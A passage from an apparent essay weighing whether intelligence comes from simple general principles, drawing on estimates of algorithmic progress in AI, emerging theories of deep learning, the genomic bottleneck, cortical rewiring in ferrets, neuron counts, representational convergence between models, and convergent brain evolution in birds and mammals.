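Companies also pay for a lot of training material that can't be derived from a general principle. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments where models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. If every new skill needs its own environment, the full recipe for a commercial model is much longer than its code. But companies may need only a varied sample of environments if practice in some of them improves performance on unrelated tasks.

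### Sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and estimates how fast software was improving. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, which has the same title, the training computation needed for the same capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 216 over three years.

Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year, based on the models that reached a given level with the least computation so far. The newsletter on software progress gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. It also notes that at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though their algorithms don't look that different.

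In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but a curve of this kind doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. On the same day Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that much of the recent rise in capabilities came from better algorithms. More efficient training lets models reach a higher level with the same computation or less, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

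This fits poorly with the view that recent gains came mainly from scaling up old ideas. But we can't tell from an overall rate whether one large idea or many small ones produced it. Reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning looks like another large idea. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

Most of the gains seem to have come from a few principles, followed by many adjustments that made them practical. This fits the middle picture fairly well, which predicts that general methods help widely but engineers also need details suited to the machine and the task. It is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of the no-simple-theory picture, in which progress on one ability carries over poorly to others, because the Transformer improved translation, programming and image recognition. However, these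 principles do not yet amount to a theory, since engineers found the Transformer by experiment and nobody could have calculated its exponent in advance.

### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that a theory which could do such calculations is beginning to appear. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They base their case on five kinds of evidence:

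- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to analyse when their size goes to infinity, and the results often hold approximately for finite ones.
- Simple laws, such as scaling laws, describe overall quantities.
- Theory can explain some of the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. With the right formulas, the best step size for a small network is also nearly the best for a large one.
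- Different networks and kinds of data show common patterns, including similar internal representations.

One of the simple laws is that when researchers train real networks by gradient descent on all the data at once, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then stays close to it. An example with one weight shows why $2/\eta$ is a boundary. If the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $h$ is the curvature, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the boundary is at $h = 20$. When $h = 15$, the factor is $-0.5$, so $w$ shrinks. When $h = 25$, the factor is $-1.5$, and $w$ overshoots further each time. Theorists can explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising near the boundary, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

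### A case that theorists have solved

The best-understood example is the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that training such a network splits into separate problems, one for each pattern in the data, if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance and the starting weights line up with the patterns.

With two layers, each problem has two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product $u = ab$ should reach the strength $s$ of the pattern. The loss is $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $a$ at the rate $b(s - ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(s - ab)$. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

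$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value of $u$. Suppose a network learns about living things. A pattern of strength 4 separates plants from animals, and a pattern of strength 1 separates birds from fish. If both start at $u_0 = 0.001$, the network will have learned these shares of each pattern:

| Time | Plants and animals | Birds and fish | Either pattern, with one layer |
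|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 75% | 98% |

A network with a single layer learns both patterns at the same pace. With two layers, each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight, so learning starts slowly and the network learns the stronger pattern first. If training stops at time 2, the network has learned the broad distinction but very little of the finer one. This may help networks generalise, since random noise in the data tends to produce weak patterns.

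The solution shows exactly how a preference for simple explanations can arise without anyone programming it in. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. But a deep linear network can compute only what a single linear layer could, so it leaves out most of what makes real networks useful. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework yet exists for networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data.

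### What the theory would leave out

Simon and colleagues expect a theory that predicts averages and other overall quantities, not one that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world. Their theory would probably fail for many small or specially built networks. It also would not explain what particular neurons represent, which they leave to interpretability research, or a model's personality and goals, whose study they compare to psychology.

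Some people object that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experimenters can measure every weight at every step, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that solvable networks are far too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone understands the whole, as the rule for step sizes already is. They agree with critics who say we need a theory of data, but consider it part of the same project rather than a replacement for it.

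They thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning before people do. That answer has looked weaker since an AI found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm without human input. Their other answer, that people need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI, doesn't depend on who finds the theory.

The most serious gap is in predicting the scaling exponents, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem. They accept that no existing theory can do this reliably for realistic networks. A theory that could calculate the exponent 0.093 from the data and the architecture would be strong evidence for their view. So far the scaling law is a regularity without an agreed explanation, roughly as Kepler's laws were before Newton.

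Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a difficulty for any theory that predicts only overall quantities, such as loss. Two networks with the same loss can work in essentially different ways, like the two that drew the same skull, so they may behave differently in new situations. An engineer who could predict the loss perfectly would still not know which of the two networks training will produce.

They hope that singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, can help with this. It describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of a network's weights by Bayesian updating. After $n$ examples, the learner favours the kind of solution with the smallest value of approximately

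$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but its $\lambda$ is lower by 10. The learner prefers the crude solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and then switches. This is another exact version of Occam's razor. Real training doesn't follow Bayesian updating, though, and how closely the two correspond is still uncertain.

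### Theories of training and theories of intelligence

A complete theory of training would explain how one family of learners fits its data, but Kosoy wants a theory of all agents, including those that learn without gradient descent. Learning mechanics also takes the objective and the data as given, so it wouldn't explain what makes a goal worth having or an action wise.

Simon and colleagues hope that their theory will apply beyond the machines it starts from, as thermodynamics did. That depends on which quantities appear in its laws. The limit $2/\eta$ contains the step size of gradient descent, so it does not apply to a learner that takes no such steps. A law about which patterns a limited learner can extract from a given dataset would be much more general.

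Simon and colleagues also leave open whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity and, if it does, whether that measure is description length. If it were close to description length, trained networks would roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and the theory of training would be connected to the shortest candidate for a theory of intelligence.

The scaling exponent could belong to either kind of theory. Many researchers think it comes mainly from the data, but Gundlach and colleagues measured different exponents for LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text, so the architecture matters too. There may still be a best possible exponent for each kind of data that no learner can beat, just as there may be a lowest exponent for multiplying matrices. A proof of such a limit would apply to brains as well as networks.

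## What brains show about built-in and learned complexity

Like a trained network, a brain grows from a description far shorter than itself. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter can carry at most 2 bits and the whole genome at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019) compared this with the brain's wiring in *A critique of pure learning*. In round figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits. A list of where every connection leads would therefore take

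$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection.

A nematode worm's genome is large enough to specify how its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect takes $302^2$ bits, or about 91,000. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough for about 2,000 such tables. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

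The human genome can't contain a list like the worm's, so it must contain rules for growing connections. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. The rules could still be numerous and specific. Even if only a hundredth of the genome affected the brain's wiring, that would be 7.5 megabytes, which is 250 times the length of nanoGPT's main code and enough for 7,500 separate rules of a kilobyte each. We can also infer little about a brain from the size of the genome it grows from, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

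Development adds structure to what the genome contains. A single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. If growth followed fixed rules and nothing else, the finished wiring would look elaborate but have a description hardly longer than the rules. Random events and experience add information of their own:

$$K(\text{adult wiring}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{egg and womb}) + K(\text{chance}) + K(\text{experience}) + c$$

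If experience alone supplied the missing $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits over 30 years, a person would have to store about 4 million new bits every second. That seems unlikely. Much of the fine detail in an adult brain therefore probably follows from rules or is accidental.

The genome limits how complex the built-in part of human learning can be. The procedure people use to learn grew from an egg cell and at most 750 megabytes of genome, which also had to cover every reflex, every innate fear and the rest of the body. A highly capable learner can therefore start from a description much shorter than the weights of OLMo 2, although 750 megabytes is still far more than a few pages.

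### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, measured how much ability can survive this kind of compression. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of 0s and 1s, loosely modelled on the molecules that growing nerve cells use to recognise each other. The small network received the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them. Labels of 37 digits would be enough to tell 100 billion neurons apart.

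The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They replaced the large network's connections with this imperfect copy and started again, for 500 rounds in the case of handwritten digits. The aim was to make the following sum small:

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

$G$ is the genome, $H(G)$ is its size, and $E_0(G)$ is the large network's error before the network itself is trained. $\gamma$ sets how much genome size counts relative to error. In practice the team fixed the genome's size and reduced the error.

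| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% in each case. A network compressed about 3,500-fold still played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start.

The genome used for the first row has 1,973 numbers, which take about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. The experiment supports Zador's claim that a small genome can encode innate abilities. It also shows why a small genome is not evidence for one general learner, since reading digits is a narrow skill and 7.5 megabytes could hold more than 900 genomes of this size.

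Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that compression would favour general features over specific ones, but the results were mixed. A genome for digits slightly slowed a network that then had to learn to recognise clothes. When the task changed from photographs to house numbers, compression helped in the early layers. A network whose first layer came from the genome reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the team copied the layer directly. Copying only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from nothing.

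The most encouraging result came from a simulated cheetah. With ordinary training, it often learned to tumble or slide along on its back. With compressed networks, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. But the genome was still about a fifth the size of the network.

On the photographs, compressed networks started with higher accuracy but then improved no faster than other networks. The genome gave them initial skill but not a better way to learn, whereas a human genome has to provide both. The method also writes what a network has learned back into its genome, which biological evolution can't do directly, as the team acknowledges. Its compression is also far less than 600,000-fold. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) has since found that a small generating network can produce equally good and much more compressible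 solutions on two further tasks, which suggests the method is not limited to pictures and games.

### How uniform the cortex is

Most evidence for a common learning principle comes from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its areas do very different jobs but have a similar layered structure, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Zador points out that the visual and auditory areas are wired quite similarly, though each has its peculiarities.

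Researchers can now check such ideas connection by connection. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a dataset from one mouse that combines recordings of about 75,000 neurons with a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to compare connected neurons with neurons whose fibres passed within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other without connecting. Neurons that responded to similar things in the videos the mouse watched were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and within and between areas.

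Ding and colleagues trained artificial networks on a simple classification task. The networks developed the same pattern, and removing connections between similar neurons harmed them more than removing random connections. Learning could therefore produce the pattern, so a mouse need not inherit it in detail. The rule covers only excitatory neurons, which make others more active, and only visual areas. Companion studies of the same mouse found that the connections of inhibitory neurons, which make others less active, depend on the type of cell, so one short rule does not cover even this cubic millimetre of brain.

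Other cell counts also show that the cortex isn't fully uniform. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, they found that neuron density varies between species, areas and layers. Before these counts, anatomists thought that a column of cortex had the same number of neurons in every mammal. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a 2026 study, found that neurons make up about 60% of cells in a touch area of the mouse cortex and about 30% in part of the human temporal lobe. Both the species and the area differ in that comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference.

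### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

If areas of cortex differ mainly in the input they receive, changing an area's input should change what it does. In newborn ferrets, researchers removed the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes as it developed.

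Primary auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that in the rewired ferrets it contained a two-dimensional map of the retina. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that cells in the rewired cortex had become as sharply selective for the orientation of edges as cells in normal visual cortex, but were arranged in a less orderly way. In visual cortex, preferred orientations rotate around points called pinwheels. The rewired cortex had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

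Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes experiments suggesting that the ferrets could see with their rewired auditory cortex. The researchers rewired only one half of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal half and right for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went left, though they should have gone right if they had experienced it as a sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired half, though less sharply than with normal vision. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets became much worse at detecting lights shown to that half but could still detect sounds.

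Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex gained a new function. They argue that detecting a light requires only a general ability to pick out signals, which the auditory cortex already had. They also argue that nobody showed that the ferrets used its new sensitivity to orientation. Telling stripes apart does seem to require more than detection, but that task doesn't test whether the ferrets used orientation either.

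Their objection is to the idea that any piece of cortex can become anything. It is weaker against the idea of a common principle, because their own explanation requires auditory cortex to perform an operation that also works on visual input. The original researchers had likewise suggested that primary sensory areas carry out similar operations on whatever input they receive. The ferret experiments don't show whether this extends to areas for language or planning.

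The rewired cortex also processed visual input less well than visual cortex would have. Mriganka Sur, who led the work, said that the environment does not "write on a blank slate" (MIT News, *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'*). Griswold and Van Hooser found that opening ferrets' eyes early caused abnormal responses to motion in their visual cortex (*Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*). Even a general learning rule may therefore depend on inherited developmental timing.

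### Counting neurons

If human intelligence came from the same principles as a monkey's, with more neurons, we would expect the human brain to be a scaled-up primate brain. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, tested this by dissolving brains and counting the cells in samples of the resulting liquid. In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy. In nonhuman primates the power is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times the neurons is only 11 times as heavy.

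The primate rule predicts that a 1.5-kilogram brain should have 93 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 86 billion in human brains of that size, while a rodent brain of the same mass would have 12 billion. The rule is less accurate for the brain's parts than for the whole, since it predicts 25 billion neurons in the human cortex, which has 16 billion.

The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion based on those four brains, and from 61 to 73 billion based on a second study of five older women. The women's brains weighed about 1.3 kilograms, and the primate rule predicts roughly 81 billion neurons for a brain of that weight. People may therefore have somewhat fewer neurons than the rule predicts, but both studies put them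 much closer to the primate figure than to the rodent one.

Two brains with the same number of neurons could be wired very differently, so having the expected number doesn't show that a brain works in the expected way. A larger number also doesn't reliably mean more intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* concludes that even among primates the evidence for a strong effect of neuron numbers on cognition "remains ambiguous".

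Given these counts, we don't need a special human kind of brain tissue to explain the size of the human brain. According to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, primates share almost all the structures and cell types found in mice. Whatever people have that mice lack probably comes from more of the same parts and changes in how they are arranged.

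### Abilities present from birth

The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and many animals manage very well without one. Some animals have skills before they have had time to learn much. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of turtles, which head for the sea as soon as they hatch.

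Researchers can separate inheritance from upbringing more cleanly in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador argues that natural selection favours inborn abilities. If one species starts life at 98% of its adult performance and its rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when it eventually leads to better performance, as it can where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

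The same division between built-in and learned complexity appears inside the brain. The hippocampus has cells that become active when an animal is in a particular place, and together these cells form a map of its surroundings. Rat pups have such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to form one is innate, but the brain forms a new map for each new environment. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth and later learn which ones belong to their family.

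Injuries suggest that the adult brain has specialised parts. People who lose a small region called the fusiform face area have lasting difficulty with faces. In mice, each whisker has its own patch of cortex. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which a small stroke destroyed one of these patches. Neighbouring cells that already responded to that patch's whisker could become more responsive to it, but only if the researchers plucked the other whiskers. No new cells began responding to it.

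A specialised part of the brain need not be innate, though. A stroke can leave someone unable to read but still able to write and speak. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for a reading area to have evolved, so learning must have produced that specialisation. Selective deficits therefore show that developed brains have many mechanisms, which is consistent with all three pictures, but not how many of those mechanisms were present at birth.

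### What a learning rule and innate drives would explain

One way to reconcile the evidence is to divide the brain, as Byrnes does, into a large part that learns and a smaller part that steers it with innate drives. Byrnes treats these drives as a reward function in *Foom & Doom 2*.

If the learning rule were simple and the drives complex, we would expect the cortex to look much the same everywhere and to make use of visual signals sent to areas that don't normally receive them. We would also expect more neurons to help without new kinds of tissue, and reading areas to develop through practice. Many innate reactions fit this account too. A rat that has never met a fox still avoids the smell of fox urine, which requires only a link between that smell and fear. A baby's interest in faces could begin as a crude attraction to face-like shapes, which then gives the learning system many faces to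 learn from.

Drives explain innate skills less well. A colt that wants to be upright still has to know how to move four legs, and it can't discover this by trial and error in a few hours unless much of the solution is already there. A stronger urge to dig might account for a longer burrow, but probably not for a more complex one. The rat's first map of space is a built-in way of representing the world, closer to the assumptions of a convolutional network than to a drive.

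The differences between cortical areas, the special connections of inhibitory cells and the timetable for opening the eyes could still be settings of a single learning rule that vary from place to place, just as engineers choose different settings for different layers of a network. But every setting makes the rule longer, and with enough of them it would be hard to distinguish one adjustable rule from many separate ones.

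So the cortex fits the simple-algorithm picture fairly well, but the whole brain does not, because too much is built in. The built-in part favours the middle picture only if a general principle can explain it. Zador's trade-off is a promising candidate, in which animals inherit what stays the same for many generations and learn what changes within a lifetime. It correctly distinguishes inherited mechanisms for dealing with trees, maps and faces from learned knowledge of particular tree locations, places and people. It also traces these mechanisms to the environment, one of Kosoy's four sources, without a new explanation for each. It doesn't explain why neurons are denser in one area of cortex than in another, which could reflect a different function, a saving of energy or an accident of growth.

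## Whether different intelligent systems turn out alike

If two animals or machines with separate histories end up with the same inner workings, something other than their histories must explain the match, such as the problems they faced, the limits they worked under, or a principle that holds for anything that learns. In Kosoy's comparison, we can learn little about planets in general from a single coastline, but the same coastline on many planets would need a general explanation.

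It is hard to find intelligent systems whose histories are really separate. AI companies train their networks on much of the same internet text, and birds and mammals have a common ancestor.

### Comparing two networks

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers usually compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that comparing the lists number by number doesn't work, because networks that start from different random weights end up with different numbers even when they share structure.

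Suppose that two networks each represent five things by a single number:

| | Network A | Network B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 20 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 2 | 50 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Cat | 4 | 10 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 9 | 95 | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | 11 | 100 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

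The numbers themselves look unrelated, but 8 of the 10 neighbours match, so the similarity score is 0.8. In general, for $n$ items and $k$ neighbours each, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in network A.

A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average. The score also depends on $k$. If we count only the nearest neighbour, the dog and the cat each have a different one in the two networks, and the score falls to 0.6. The score also ignores distances. In network A the dog is three times as far from the cat as from the wolf, while in network B it is the other way round.

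### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of score to compare 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. The models that solved the most tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. The paper also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar.

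"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, pictures and captions are like those shadows, and a good enough learner can use either to infer the reality that produced them.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a model that learns more tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would rule out many complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

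They support the idea with a proof about an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If umbrellas make up 10% of all observations but 40% of those close to rain, they are four times as common near rain as they are overall. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, this ratio is the same in the pictures and the captions, so a network trained only on the pictures will learn the same similarities as one trained only on the captions.

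This short theory predicts similarities between systems that have no data in common. But real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech, to use Huh and colleagues' own example. The agreement they measured between language and vision was also low, at most 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

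### Stricter measures

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. When the list of numbers a network produces for each item is long compared with the number of items, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once give unrelated networks a positive score. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

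To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, a raw score $s$ above $\tau$ becomes

$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

and anything below $\tau$ becomes zero. With $\tau = 0.4$, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

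After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models are increasingly alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are or in the overall arrangement.

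*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow, because the whole-arrangement measures all depended on distances. The researchers instead joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. In the example above, both networks link the dog to the wolf and the car to the bus, but they differ on the other two links, so they score 0.5. Among real models, the sets of links did become more alike as the models grew more capable, but the trend faded as the researchers required the lengths of the links to agree more closely.

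The most damaging result comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which found that the agreement between a vision model and a language model on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be any vehicles, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall is not just a quirk of the measure.

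When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed the same at every collection size. So vision and language models both group cars with other cars, but they differ in which cars they treat as most alike. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer only up to about 100 to 250 words. The original trend has also weakened, since recent language models that do better on reasoning tests no longer match vision models correspondingly better.

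Agreement on categories is still a regularity, and it roughly matches the middle picture's prediction that systems are alike where they face the same world and differ where their inputs differ. It is weaker evidence for the simple-algorithm picture, which is about methods, because two networks could group the same things together by quite different calculations, just as two networks drew the same skull in different ways.

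### Shared data or a shared world

Models might also agree because they learned from the same examples. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this on pairs of small networks. Increasing the share of training examples that two networks had in common generally made them more alike. In another experiment, both networks saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but the researchers varied how much their tasks overlapped, from not at all (one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit) to completely (both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour). The more the tasks overlapped, the more alike the networks became.

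In Kosoy's terms, these experiments varied the environment and the goal separately, and changing either one made a difference. But the two networks in each pair had the same architecture, and all the networks were tiny by current standards.

Architecture could also cause similarity. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so training made them less alike. However, Gröger and colleagues found this kind of score to be inflated. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained models. It also acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effect of shared training data from that of a shared world.

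The hypothesis should have its best chance in physics and chemistry, where exact laws apply. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of text and others as atoms in three dimensions, yet some pairs with one model of each kind agreed more than any pair of vision and language models had. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more it resembled the best model.

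But training data affected the similarity more than architecture did. And when Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures very unlike those in their training data, nearly all of them produced much the same representation, which contained little information. Models can therefore be alike because they share a limitation, so similarity alone doesn't show that their representations are accurate.

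Richens and colleagues proved that an agent with many goals needs a model of its world, which is another reason to expect some agreement between systems. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found shared structure in networks that learn to predict the same environment, although architecture limited how much they shared.

### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Ravens plan ahead and crows use tools, but their brains look very different from ours. A mammal's neocortex, the main part of the cortex, has six layers, while a bird has clusters of neurons with no obvious order. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

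The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge and found circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited them. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the two regions grow from different parts of the pallium, the upper part of the developing forebrain. He concluded that the circuits had evolved separately.

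Several studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly support separate evolution. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compares chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, sensory signals pass through three kinds of neuron. The first receives them, the second combines them and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers marked new neurons in chick embryos at different ages to see when each kind forms.

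The finished circuits in the chick and the mouse work alike, but they develop in a different order and in different places. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, while the last ones in the chick take no part in the circuit. The ridge also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and an area for smell.

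The neurons differ too. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025). According to the press release *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*, birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons have evolved differently. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine.

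If evolution produced the same three-step circuit twice from different cells, the circuit is probably a good solution to a problem both groups faced. This favours the middle picture. It would also fit the simple-algorithm picture if the circuit carried out one general learning procedure, but nobody has shown that it does.

Inheritance could still explain part of the likeness. Both groups started with a pallium, the same inhibitory neurons and some of the same genetic switches, which a third study found in mice, chickens and humans. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a 2026 study of turtles and geckos, argues that the common ancestor's ridge already had some of its present organisation. In geckos, one circuit forms in the mammalian order and another in the bird order, which complicates the picture further.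 Two groups that inherit the same parts may evolve similar brains even if no general law of intelligence requires it.

Octopuses started with far fewer of these parts. They solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and escape from tanks, but their cognitive structures have nothing in common with ours except that they consist of neurons. Similar abilities therefore come from very different circuits. A theory about circuits would have to leave octopuses out, while a theory about what any agent must compute might cover them. The evidence that the abilities are similar is also weaker than it looks. People study crows and octopuses because these animals do things that people recognise as clever, which selects for examples that resemble us.

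### The general factor in people

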